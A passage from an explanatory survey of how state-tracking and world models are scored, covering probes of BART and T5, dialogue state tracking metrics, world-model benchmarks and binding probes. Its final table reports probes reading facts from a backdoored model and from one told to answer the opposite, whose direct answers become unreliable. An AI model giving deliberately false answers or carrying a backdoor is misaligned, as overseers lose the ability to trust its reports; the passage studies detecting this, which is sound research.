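A low strict score may be due to the probe. When Li and colleagues varied the probe but kept BART's encoder fixed, the whole-state score in Alchemy changed greatly.

First they replaced the proposition embedder, which encoded a sentence, with a small network that took a hand-built list of numbers giving the beaker's position and the amount of each colour. The per-entity score fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, which is below the "nothing has changed" baseline, and the whole-state score fell from 7.55% to 0.71%. Then they replaced the linear probe with a BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors. It got 53.5% of whole states right, about seven times as many as the linear probe. Under the product rule, that corresponds to getting about 91% of beakers right.

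Changing the localizer had smaller effects. In TextWorld, using only the last mention of each entity raised T5's whole-state score from 53.8% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues also tried decoding the facts about one entity from mentions of another, for example whether the chest is open from the words "old key". BART's per-entity score fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, while its whole-state score stayed at 50.2%. They ran this comparison on a restricted set of entities, so the figures differ from those in the table. But in Alchemy, a probe that used the words for the wrong beaker barely beat the most-frequent-state baseline.

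The 53.5% is hard to interpret because a decoder of that size might work out the final state itself, using the encoder's output only to recover the text. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of decoder on a randomly initialised model, and it got no states right. This suggests that the decoder needs something from the trained encoder, but that could be just the words, since random weights may scramble those too.

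*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis, describes a later experiment in which BART-base was trained directly on the task, both to continue Alchemy texts and to write out the current state. Given the initial state and the instructions, it got 92.2% of beakers and 57.8% of whole states right. The decoder's 53.5% is close to that whole-state score, so it may largely show what a network of this kind can learn to compute from the text. The encoder could still have held some of the state in a form that a linear probe can't find, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

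The Othello studies offer a cleaner comparison because *Emergent World Representations* includes a control. Non-linear probes did far better than linear ones on the trained model, but on a randomly initialised network they only reduced the lowest error rate per square from about 27% to about 25%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something in the trained model rather than from the probes' extra capacity alone.

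Strict scoring would make the choice of probe look even more important for Othello, because a probe would have to get all 64 squares of a board right. If errors were independent, a linear probe trained on the original colour labels, at 75% per square, would essentially never get a whole board right. The non-linear probe, at 98.7%, would get 43% of boards, and the linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained on "mine" and "yours", at 99.6%, would get 77%. The last two probes differ by less than one point per square but would differ by 34 points per board. A reader who saw only the first probe's whole-board score would conclude that the model does not represent the board at all.

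*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why some people would discount a state that only a powerful probe can find. If the information is highly entangled, they argue, the model may not have really learned to represent the board. The paper compares this to a climate model, which we would not credit with understanding jet streams. For Othello, the relabelled linear probe answered this objection. Nobody has done the same for the Alchemy decoder, so the objection still applies to its 53.5% result.

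### Swapping one beaker's description

Neither strict nor partial-credit probe scores show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the encoder's vectors and checked whether the decoder's text changed to match.

In one experiment, researchers took two texts with the same opening description. The next instruction drains the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. The researchers encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the other text. This produced a mixture that came from no actual text. If the vectors represent the beakers' current contents, the mixture should describe a situation in which both beakers are empty, and the decoder should avoid instructions to drain, pour or mix either one.

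With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixed encoding were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unmixed encodings. With BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The BART result is less complete, since 64.8% of its instructions after the swap were compatible with an empty second beaker, compared with 87.7% when the text described that beaker being emptied.

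Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, object that every text in this experiment used the same operation, draining a beaker completely. The word "drain" is enough to determine the final state, whatever the beaker contained before. The swap therefore shows that the encoder marks a beaker's description when the beaker is drained, and that the decoder responds to the mark. It does not show that the description would contain the right amount and colour after a pour. Testing that would require a version of the experiment with pours and mixes.

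Other evidence suggests that BART makes little use of the state in ordinary text. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* reports a test on 100 Alchemy texts of whether the next instruction a model rates most probable is physically possible. It was possible 48% of the time for BART fine-tuned only on text, compared with about 46% for random choice, and 70% and 74% of the time for the two versions trained with state descriptions. With 100 cases, the uncertainty is about five points either way, so BART could be at most slightly better than chance. The disagreement with the swap experiment may arise partly because that experiment used artificially generated text, on which the linear probe also did far better (88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of whole states).

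When a model writes something impossible, it may have inferred the wrong state, or it may have inferred the right one and continued badly. Li's 2023 thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, describes a procedure for telling these apart and shows that extra training on state descriptions can correct some errors in the inferred state. In some cases, 500 annotated states helped as much as 1,000 to 9,000 additional training texts.

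### What a sceptic and a proponent can conclude

A sceptic could point out that most beaker states in Alchemy are easy to predict. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of them were the same as at the start and another 24.9% had become empty, often through an explicit instruction to empty the beaker. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial contents with later events. The probe was right about 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the harder ones.

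The probe's mistakes support this reading. In Li and colleagues' error analysis, when the BART probe was wrong about a beaker, it gave the initial contents 36.8% of the time and "empty" the other 63.2%. If both analyses describe much the same probe, more than 99% of its answers were either "unchanged" or "empty". A sceptic can reasonably say that the probe had learned to detect emptied beakers and showed almost no sign of following liquid from one beaker to another. Readers couldn't tell this from the 75% per-entity score, though the 7.6% score on whole states at least suggests that something is wrong.

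The same argument is weaker for TextWorld. Kim and Schuster point out that many facts there are true in every game, and that even with those facts excluded, giving the most common answer is right 88.5% of the time, which makes 96.9% less impressive. But if a state had 20 independent units, 88.5% accuracy on each would get about 9% of whole states right. T5's probe got 53.8%, and the best control in the original table got 14.4%. Common answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the 88.5% may not be calculated over exactly the same units as the other figures.

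A proponent can add that a linear probe gives only a lower limit on what the encoder contains, and that the swap changed the models' output in the expected direction. Even a mark for "emptied" is information about the current situation, and it was found in words that describe an earlier one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a moderate version of this position, treating the swap as tentative evidence that the models represent the state approximately. Kim and Schuster call the results inconclusive because the low score on hard cases could come from the experimental setup or from a real lack of ability.

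Li and colleagues call the models' implicit representations approximate and error-prone. They list as a limitation that the main probe recovered at most 53.8% of whole states, on tasks they think most people would find very simple. They also leave open whether the models' mistakes in writing come from mistakes in the underlying state. They do claim that the encoders represent meaning in a narrow sense, because a simple probe can read facts about entities from them and an experimenter can edit those facts. The evidence supports this claim for some kinds of fact, such as whether a door is open or a beaker has been drained.

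People may find such tasks harder than the comparison implies. In the experiments behind *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, participants read short stories under a time limit and then said where one object had ended up. In stories with three objects they were right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have placed all three objects correctly in only about 27% of stories. (They could not necessarily reread the text, which the encoders in effect can.)

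Those experiments also show that the scores of BART and T5 are a poor guide to current models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect on stories with up to four objects. Each story came with a single question, though, so these are per-fact scores. A probe for the whole state might still do badly on a much larger model than BART. Tang and colleagues found this with CodeLlama-13B, whose activations at the end of the text encoded the contents of the box in question but not those of the other boxes.

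## Absent facts, carried-over errors and disputed labels

Even a predictor with no language model got most entities in TextWorld right. Guessing is even easier when a model has to track a situation over many steps, since most facts at any given step are absent or unchanged. Tracking over time also causes problems for strict scores, because a single early mistake, or a mistake in the reference answers, can stay in the state until the end.

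### Empty slots

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in dialogue state tracking. A system that books hotels and trains keeps a record of the user's requests, such as hotel-area = centre, and updates it after every turn. The designers fix the list of slots (hotel-area, train-day and so on) in advance, and each filled slot is one fact. According to *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022), the main benchmark is MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between two people playing a tourist and a travel clerk.

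Slot accuracy is the share of slots that the tracker gets right, and leaving an unmentioned slot empty counts as right:

$$SA = \frac{T - M - W}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of slots, $M$ is the number of slots the user has filled but the tracker missed or got wrong, and $W$ is the number of slots the tracker filled that should be empty.

In *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking*, Moghe, Steedman and Birch (2021) use a short calculation to explain why they don't report slot accuracy on MultiWOZ. Their version has 135 slots, of which about five are filled at a time. A tracker that gets three of the five right and gives wrong values for the other two has a slot accuracy of 133/135, or about 98%. A tracker that never fills in anything would score 130/135, or 96%, which is only about two points lower even though it captures nothing the user wants.

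With fewer slots the effect is smaller but still large. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, used a version of MultiWOZ with 30 slots, where about 85% of test dialogues fill fewer than 12. They ran ten trackers and scored each in several ways. Slot accuracy ranged only from 96.5% to 97.6%, while joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole state is right, ranged from 47.0% to 61.3%. Four of the ten show how the ranking depends on the score (all figures are percentages):

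| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Slot accuracy | F1 | Relative slot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 61.3 | 97.1 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| SimpleTOD | 56.1 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| COMER | 48.8 | 96.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| SUMBT | 47.0 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 83.8 |

TripPy has the highest joint goal accuracy of the ten trackers and the lowest F1. The slot accuracies imply that it gets about 0.88 slots wrong per turn, compared with 0.72 for SimpleTOD, but its mistakes fall in fewer turns. In turns with at least one error, TripPy gets about 2.3 slots wrong on average and SimpleTOD 1.6. The effective number of units is about 16 for TripPy and between 20 and 25 for the other nine. TripPy is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the whole record to be right, and SimpleTOD for someone who wants the fewest wrong facts.

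The last column shows relative slot accuracy, the remedy Kim and colleagues propose, which replaces $T$ with the number of slots filled in the prediction, the reference or both. In the 135-slot example, the score drops from 98% to 60% (3/5). The measure is similar to the Jaccard index, which would give 43% (3/7) because it counts each wrong value twice. Across the ten trackers, the gap between best and worst widens from 1.1 points to 5.5.

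The new score is also flawed, because it gives 0 to a turn where the user has not yet asked for anything and the tracker correctly leaves every slot empty. Aksu and Chen (2024), in *Granular Change Accuracy*, found that this greatly lowers the score when they test a tracker on a single domain, such as taxis, that most turns never mention.

Another common score, average goal accuracy, ignores absent facts because it checks only the slots filled in the reference. It is a form of recall, so a tracker can add false facts without lowering its score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two trackers each find one of three true facts and score 1/3, although one fills three slots that should be empty and the other fills only one. Relative slot accuracy gives the first tracker 0.17 and the second 0.25.

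### Copying the previous state

Tests of world models, which predict how a situation changes after an action, have the same weakness. Lin (2026), in *SCRATCHWORLD*, built such a test from programs in Scratch, a visual programming language in which users stack blocks into scripts. Running the program gives the true next state, so nobody has to label anything by hand. A state consists of fields such as a character's position, its costume or the player's score, and Lin uses three main measures of how well a model predicts them:

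- Full-state field accuracy: the share of all fields with the right value.
- Presence-only changed-field F1: the F1 for naming the fields that changed, whatever values the model gives them.
- Value-aware changed-field F1: the same, except that a field counts only if the model also gives its new value correctly, within a small tolerance for numbers.

In Lin's example, a player presses the right arrow in a fruit-catching game, which normally moves a basket 40 steps. The basket is at position 208, so it would reach 248, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. There it catches an apple, which raises the score and makes a penguin change costume. Six of the state's 496 fields change.

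| Prediction | Full-state accuracy | Presence-only F1 | Value-aware F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 98.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the basket moves, to 248 | 98.8% | 28.6% | 0% |
| The true next state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second prediction includes one of the six changed fields and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/6 and its presence-only F1 is 2/7. Full-state accuracy gives it the same score as the prediction that nothing happens.

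Lin measured what copying is worth on real test items as well. On long sequences of actions in synthetic programs, copying the starting state got 91.4% of fields right. On single steps where something did change, it scored 0% on changed fields, as it must. (The two figures come from different sets of items, so they show how the measures behave and not how one predictor does on one test.)

Seven language models had value-aware scores between 0% and 30% on the synthetic programs when given the current state and the action but not the program. Showing them the program raised the scores to between 42% and 55%, so not knowing the rules explains only part of the failure. On 72 changes taken from real users' projects, every model scored 0% without the program. The synthetic figures come from only 17 items, and stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores matter less than the contrast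 with full-state accuracy.

F1 scored only on changes does not measure how well a model handles cases where nothing changes, so Lin separately reports how often a model correctly predicts no change. Kimi-K3 had the second-best changed-field score, 27.3%, but was right in only 46% of the cases without a change and predicted false changes in the rest. Another model scored 0% on changes and 100% on cases without a change, the same scores a program that always answers "no change" would get. When Lin altered one condition in a scenario and asked for the new outcome, models that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.75 across the seven models.

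A baseline can also explain a score that looks like guessing. In another of Lin's tasks, the model says whether a given event will happen during a sequence of actions. The event happens in half of the 120 cases, so always answering no scores 50%. The seven models scored between 50.0% and 52.5% because they almost always answered no, not because they were guessing. In 840 answers, they predicted an event only 12 times, and 10 of those predictions were right. Their combined precision was 83% and their recall about 2%, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

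Lin also asked the models for the state after up to 20 actions, without feedback. Between 2 and 20 actions, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on the full state and by 14.2 points on hidden fields, which are those the screen does not show, such as variables and messages waiting for delivery. After 20 actions, the models still had between 88% and 95% of the full state right, about what copying achieved on the other set of long sequences. The steeper fall on hidden fields suggests that the models lose track of what they can't see, but it could also mean that hidden fields change more often. Only a copying baseline for those fields alone would settle which explanation is right.

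ByteSized32-State-Prediction, an earlier benchmark for text games, also uses a game engine to check a model's predictions. Lin argues that comparing whole states, as such tests do, merges the ability to pick the fields that change with the ability to work out their new values.

Designers can also stop rewarding copying by changing what the model has to produce. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes models that write out the full next state from models that write only the change. Predicting only the change suits web pages, where an action typically alters a few elements on a page thousands of tokens long. Predicting the full state suits short descriptions and long simulations, because each step then starts from a complete record.

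### One early mistake, counted at every turn

Joint goal accuracy is whole-state exact match taken turn by turn. If $P_t$ is the tracker's state after turn $t$, $G_t$ is the reference state and the dialogue has $n$ turns, then

$$JGA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[P_t = G_t]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two states are identical and 0 otherwise. In MultiWOZ the state accumulates. If the user asks for a hotel in the centre at turn 1, that fact stays in the state until the user changes it. A tracker that gets the area wrong and never corrects it scores zero on every later turn, however well it handles everything else.

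Kim and colleagues checked how often this happens with SOM-DST, one of their ten trackers. Of 999 test dialogues, 642 ended with a wrong state. In most of these, the first wrong state came near the beginning of the dialogue. Only 59 of the 642 had a fully correct state again between the first mistake and the last turn, which Kim and colleagues attribute to coincidence or inconsistent labels. In the other 583, the score stayed at zero after the first mistake.

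They conclude that joint goal accuracy underestimates trackers. This is only partly right, because the metric is a poor measure of how many mistakes a tracker makes but a fair measure of how often the state is right. SOM-DST's joint goal accuracy was 52.4% over all turns, but only 357 of the 999 dialogues, or 36%, ended with the right state. Early turns have few filled slots and are easy to get entirely right, so averaging over turns makes the tracker look better than it is by the time the system makes a booking. Carried-over errors also still matter. If the user wants the centre but the tracker has recorded the north, the system will search for the wrong hotels at turn 8 just as it did at turn 2.

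It also can't distinguish an old mistake that persists from new mistakes that the old one caused. Moghe and colleagues read predictions for 200 dialogues and observed that an early wrong state leads to further errors. A tracker with that problem needs a different fix from one that never revisits its first answer, but both can have the same score.

The gap between strict and partial credit can be very wide. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Kim, Galley and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition in which 25 teams submitted trackers for a large new dataset. The organisers' baseline had a joint goal accuracy of 0.254 and an average goal accuracy of 0.560, so it found more than half of the filled slots but got the whole state right only a quarter of the time. The winning tracker scored 0.865 and 0.971, beating the baseline by 61 points on the strict score and 41 on the partial-credit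 score.

Joint scores in that competition were higher than on other public datasets, partly because the organisers defined the state to include only the slots of services that the current turn concerned. A mistake about a flight therefore lowered the score only while the conversation was about flights, whereas in MultiWOZ it would count until the conversation ended. The organisers also gave partial credit for near matches on free-text values. A tracker that scores 0.8 under these rules may be no better than one that scores 0.6 on MultiWOZ.

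### Counting a mistake once

Two later scores try to stop the repeated counting. Flexible goal accuracy, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a turn full credit if the whole state is right and none if the tracker makes a new mistake. If the only errors are old ones, it gives partial credit that grows with time. With the usual setting, a turn that comes $k$ turns after the mistake gets

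$$1 - e^{-0.5k}$$

which is 0.39 one turn later and 0.92 after five.

Granular change accuracy, which Aksu and Chen propose, drops turns altogether and counts changes to the state. Each change is correct ($C$), a wrong value ($W$), missed ($M$) or an addition that should not be there ($O$). From these counts they calculate four quantities:

$$V_P = \frac{C}{C+W+O}, \quad V_R = \frac{C}{C+W+M}, \quad L_P = \frac{C+W}{C+W+O}, \quad L_R = \frac{C+W}{C+W+M}$$

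The first two are precision and recall for the slot values, and the last two are precision and recall for detecting that a slot is filled, whatever its value. The final score is their weighted harmonic mean, with a weight of 0.9 on each value term and 0.1 on each of the others. Some trackers also separate detecting slots from predicting values. The tracker in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) first selects the relevant slots and then predicts their values.

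Aksu and Chen compare the scores on an invented six-turn dialogue. The user fills one slot at turn 1 and a second at turn 6, and says nothing relevant in between. One tracker gets the first slot right and the second wrong (a late error). Another gets the first wrong, never corrects it, and gets the second right (an early error).

| Score (%) | Late error | Early error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint goal accuracy | 83.3 | 0 |
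| Relative slot accuracy | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| Flexible goal accuracy | 83.3 | 59.8 |
| Granular change accuracy | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Each tracker gets one fact right and one wrong, but joint goal accuracy puts them 83 points apart. For the early error, flexible goal accuracy gives the six turns 0, 0.39, 0.63, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92, which average 0.598. Granular change accuracy counts one correct change and one wrong value for both trackers. The value terms are then 1/2, the other two terms are 1, and the weighted mean is $2/(0.9 \cdot 2 + 0.9 \cdot 2 + 0.1 + 0.1) \approx 0.526$. (Aksu and Chen give 52.38, which is what weights of 1 and 0.1 would produce.)

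Flexible goal accuracy still favours the tracker with the late error, since it averages over turns and gives credit for the four in which nothing happens. A single new mistake also loses the credit for everything else in that turn. On real MultiWOZ dialogues, this can give a higher score to a dialogue with a smaller share of correct slots. Aksu and Chen show one dialogue where a tracker got three of five slots right and scored 34.8, and another where one slot in four was right and the score was 48.8. The second dialogue was longer, with most of its mistakes near the end. The early-error tracker also gets 0.92 for turn 6 while its state is still wrong, so a state that nobody should act on can score close to 1.

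Granular change accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how long a mistake lasts. The two trackers in the example make the same number of mistakes, but at turn 3 one has the state entirely right and the other has it entirely wrong. The score also isn't fully independent of where mistakes fall. Its correlation with how unevenly mistakes are spread over the turns was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for flexible goal accuracy. The choice of weights is also a matter of judgement.

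A single number cannot measure both how many mistakes a tracker makes and how long its state stays wrong, so it makes sense to report both a score per change and the share of dialogues with a correct final state. SimpleTOD would probably do better than TripPy on the score per change, though that depends on how long each tracker's mistakes last.

### Wrong labels and different wording

All these scores assume that the reference labels are right, but in MultiWOZ they often aren't. Crowdworkers wrote them, and Jacqmin and colleagues describe inconsistent and wrong labels as a major problem with the dataset. By 2022, other researchers had released four further versions to try to fix them.

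Strict scoring magnifies label errors as well as model errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of one another, then by the product rule a perfect model scores only 0.82 on whole states with 20 facts. In a dialogue, a label that is wrong at turn 2 can also stay wrong until the end, so joint goal accuracy counts the annotator's mistake at every turn from then on.

Exact match can also fail a correct answer because of its wording. *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (Gu and Yang, 2024) gives two examples from MultiWOZ. In one, a user asks for a taxi to "pizza hut fen ditton" and the tracker copies this exactly, but the reference has "fenditton" as one word. In the other, another tracker answers "the gonville hotel" where the reference has "gonville hotel".

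A wrong label can also let a wrong answer pass. In one dialogue the system recommends All Saints Church and the user accepts. The tracker should have recorded the church but didn't. The annotator had left it out as well, so exact match scored the turn as correct.

In one test, GPT-4 was a less accurate judge than string matching against corrected labels. Gu and Yang had GPT-4 read the dialogue and decide, without reference labels, whether each turn's new facts were correct and complete. They scored only the new facts so that one disputed value would not count at every later turn. On a sample of 100 dialogues, string matching against the labels of MultiWOZ 2.4, one of the corrected versions, agreed with human judgement on 94.8% of turns, compared with 90.9% for GPT-4.

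The judge was worse, at least with a 2024 model, because it made mistakes of its own. It rejected a departure time of 17:15 because the user had said "after 17:15", and it rejected a request for a zero-star hotel because no such hotel could exist. The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of both methods, since people checked only the turns on which the two disagreed and would have missed any mistake that both made.

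MultiWOZ test dialogues have about seven turns on average. If string matching judges 94.8% of turns correctly and its errors are independent, about a third of dialogues contain at least one misjudged turn. A difference of a point or two in joint goal accuracy between two trackers may therefore reflect which one follows the annotators' habits more closely.

### Finer and coarser descriptions

Suppose the reference answer is that the key is in the desk, and the model's answer is that it is in the desk's top drawer. The model's answer may be correct and more precise, but exact match marks it wrong. A looser rule that accepts any answer implying the reference would mark it correct, even if the drawer was made up.

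Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, ran into this problem on a larger scale. They asked five language models to turn descriptions of situations into formal games, with players, states, possible actions and the probabilities of what follows. They compared each game with a reference they had written. The comparison ignores names and order, so a state called "won" can match one called "victory". Coverage, which corresponds to recall, is the share of the reference's structure that the model's game reproduces, and precision is the share of the game's structure that the reference supports.

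To test the scoring itself, Djaffal and colleagues first wrote ten small candidates by hand that should have scored nearly perfectly. Three did not, and the lowest had a precision of 0.94 but an F1 of 0.68. They say this candidate misses almost nothing but branches more finely than the reference, and that the extra detail lowers its score.

The numbers don't quite fit that explanation. The candidate's coverage was 0.53, so by their definition about half of the reference's structure had no match. Adding branches to a complete model should lower precision but not coverage. Perhaps splitting one reference state into several stopped the program from recognising any of them, which would be a fault in the matching, or perhaps the candidate did leave something out. We can't tell from an F1 of 0.68 whether the candidate is wrong or only more detailed.

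For nine games with known rules, 134 of 135 versions generated by language models passed a strict check for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the average F1 was 0.37. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate alternatives. Agreement depended more on the game than on the model, as one would expect if some games allow several reasonable descriptions. But some versions added structure that was plainly wrong. In one auction-like game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out, and its version had 101 states and an F1 of 0.04.

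The method of matching also changed the ranking. Djaffal and colleagues scored the same games with a simpler method that compares collections of features instead of aligning the two structures:

| Model | F1, aligned structures | F1, collections of features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.27 | 0.71 |
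| Claude Opus 5 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Qwen moves from third place to first. The simpler method gives credit for the right pieces even if they fit together differently, much as Model A got credit for the right people and objects in the Ana and Ben example.

A better remedy is to compare how the two models behave. Two models are bisimilar if every step in either one has a matching step in the other, and the resulting states also match. A model that splits a state in two without changing what can happen next would then count as equivalent to the reference. Djaffal and colleagues plan to use such a comparison. It would handle harmless detail, but somebody would still have to decide which differences are harmless, since a drawer, for example, matters if the next instruction is to open it.

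### Predicting the next state as text

When a world model writes the next state in ordinary language, nearly every comparison depends partly on wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such models in five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The model receives the true history and predicts the environment's next message and whether the task is complete. Since the history is always correct, earlier mistakes can't carry over.

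The table gives the percentage of exact matches. The prompts for the first two models included three examples, and the third model was trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions in each environment.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
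| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better from a prompt alone. Fine-tuning gives nearly perfect results in the two environments where the model also gets a full description of the starting state.

Fine-tuning and examples probably teach a model phrasing, among other things. Without examples, GPT-5 matched only 13.1% of SciWorld's messages and 9.2% of TextWorld's. A model can learn some of the rules from three examples, but it also sees the exact wording of the environment's replies. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned Qwen model matched the reference exactly 48.9% of the time, and its F1 on individual words was 79.2%. Neither figure shows how often it was right, because a reply can share most of its words with the reference and still contain the wrong price, or share few and mean the same thing.

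A more direct check is whether the predictions are good enough to act on. Li, Wang and colleagues had agents (language models that choose actions) work through whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen world model. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and divided the success rate by the rate agents achieve when they work in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions planned in the simulation succeed as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

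The average ratio was 0.92 for TextWorld and 0.67 for WebShop, although exact match was lower for TextWorld (70.6%) than for WebShop (79.1%). Many of the TextWorld mismatches must have been harmless. Li, Wang and colleagues treat exact match there as a lower limit, since several sentences can describe the same state. TextWorld's tasks were also easy for the agents, which solved nearly all of them in the real environment and so may have had room to recover from a bad prediction. In WebShop, where search results vary widely, the simulation can drift from the real shop over several steps. A test that restores the true history at every step cannot detect this drift.

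## Relations between entities

A model can recognise every person, place and object in a text without knowing who has what. In the Ana and Ben example, Model A named the right people and objects but swapped the objects, assigning the torch to Ana and the key to Ben. A score that checks the people and the objects separately can't detect this mistake, because both lists are the same whoever holds the key.

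If $n$ people each hold a different one of $n$ objects, a score that checks only the lists of people and objects treats $n!$ situations as identical, which is 2 for two people and 120 for five. In the texts that Feng and colleagues used, two people each have a country, an occupation and a food, so the same eight words fit $2^3 = 8$ situations. In TextWorld, nearly every state that the BART probe got wrong contained a wrong relation.

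*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes the practical version of the problem. Language models with access to calendars, email and documents never called the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing. They rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch, or emailed the wrong Alex. A score for choosing tools would be perfect. (In some tasks several documents fitted the request, so part of the failure was acting without asking.)

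### Building facts out of separate words

Feng and colleagues designed their propositional probes to decode the items and the binding separately. They trained the probes only on template texts, such as "Carol lives in Italy", and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories.

The first component is a set of domain probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. A domain probe takes the activation at one token and outputs either a value, such as Italy, or nothing. Each value has a direction, which is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values in the domain. The probe outputs the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every product is below a threshold.

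The binding comes from an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt. The activation for a name or an attribute is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for the entity it belongs to:

$$Z_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b(k), \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = f'(\text{country}) + b'(k)$$

Here $k$ is 0 for the first person and 1 for the second. If an experimenter replaces Alice's $b(0)$ with $b(1)$, the model answers that Alice lives in Bob's country.

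To find the directions that carry this information, Feng and colleagues erased the binding and looked for changes that restored it:

1. They took short texts about two people and their countries, estimated the average difference between the two people's binding vectors, and moved each activation halfway towards the other. The model could then only guess which country went with which person.
2. They added a small change $x$ to one name and $y$ to its country, with opposite changes to the other pair, and measured $F(x, y)$, the probability that the model gives the right country. With no change, $F$ is 0.5.
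3. They calculated the matrix of second derivatives $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$, which is large for pairs of changes that restore the binding together.
4. They kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. These form the binding subspace.

The similarity between two activations is then

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ contains their strengths. A simple lookup algorithm assembles the facts. It finds all the names in the text, then takes each country, occupation and food that the other probes have found and assigns it to the name with the highest similarity. Nothing stops it from giving both countries to the same person.

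The model uses this subspace. When Feng and colleagues swapped two people's activations within its 50 dimensions, the model's answers swapped too, even in texts about three people. Swapping activations within random subspaces of any size did not have this effect.

### What a probe scores without binding

Feng and colleagues also replaced the binding subspace with a random one of the same size. Each domain probe still found exactly the right values in 99% to 100% of the template texts, but the assembled facts scored 0.00 on exact match and 0.33 on the Jaccard index.

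That Jaccard index corresponds to identifying every item but not which person it belongs to. If three of the six facts are right, the probe has also output three false facts and missed three true ones, so the index is $3/(3+3+3) = 3/9$. A probe that assigned both countries, both occupations and both foods to the same person would always get three facts right. The random subspace probably behaved much like this, because an independent coin flip for each fact would have given a slightly higher average, about 0.36, and would occasionally have got every fact in a text right.

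A Jaccard index of 0.33 is therefore the baseline for binding in this closed world, although guessing facts at random would score near zero. Per-fact accuracy would not reveal binding errors. The 60 names and 71 attributes make 4,260 candidate facts, so a probe with three false additions and three misses labels 99.86% of them correctly, the same score as a probe that outputs nothing.

A learned subspace did hardly better than the random one. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a subspace in which swapping two people's activations swaps the model's answers. With 50 dimensions, it could swap the first two people, but probes based on that subspace scored 0.00 on exact match and 0.35 on Jaccard. A subspace can evidently contain enough information to change the model's answers and still be of little use for identifying which words belong together.

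### Whether the decoded facts remain faithful

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with questioning the model, first on ordinary texts and then in settings designed to make its answers unreliable. EM stands for whole-state exact match.

| Texts | Questioning, EM | Questioning, Jaccard | Probes, EM | Probes, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
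| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| English stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

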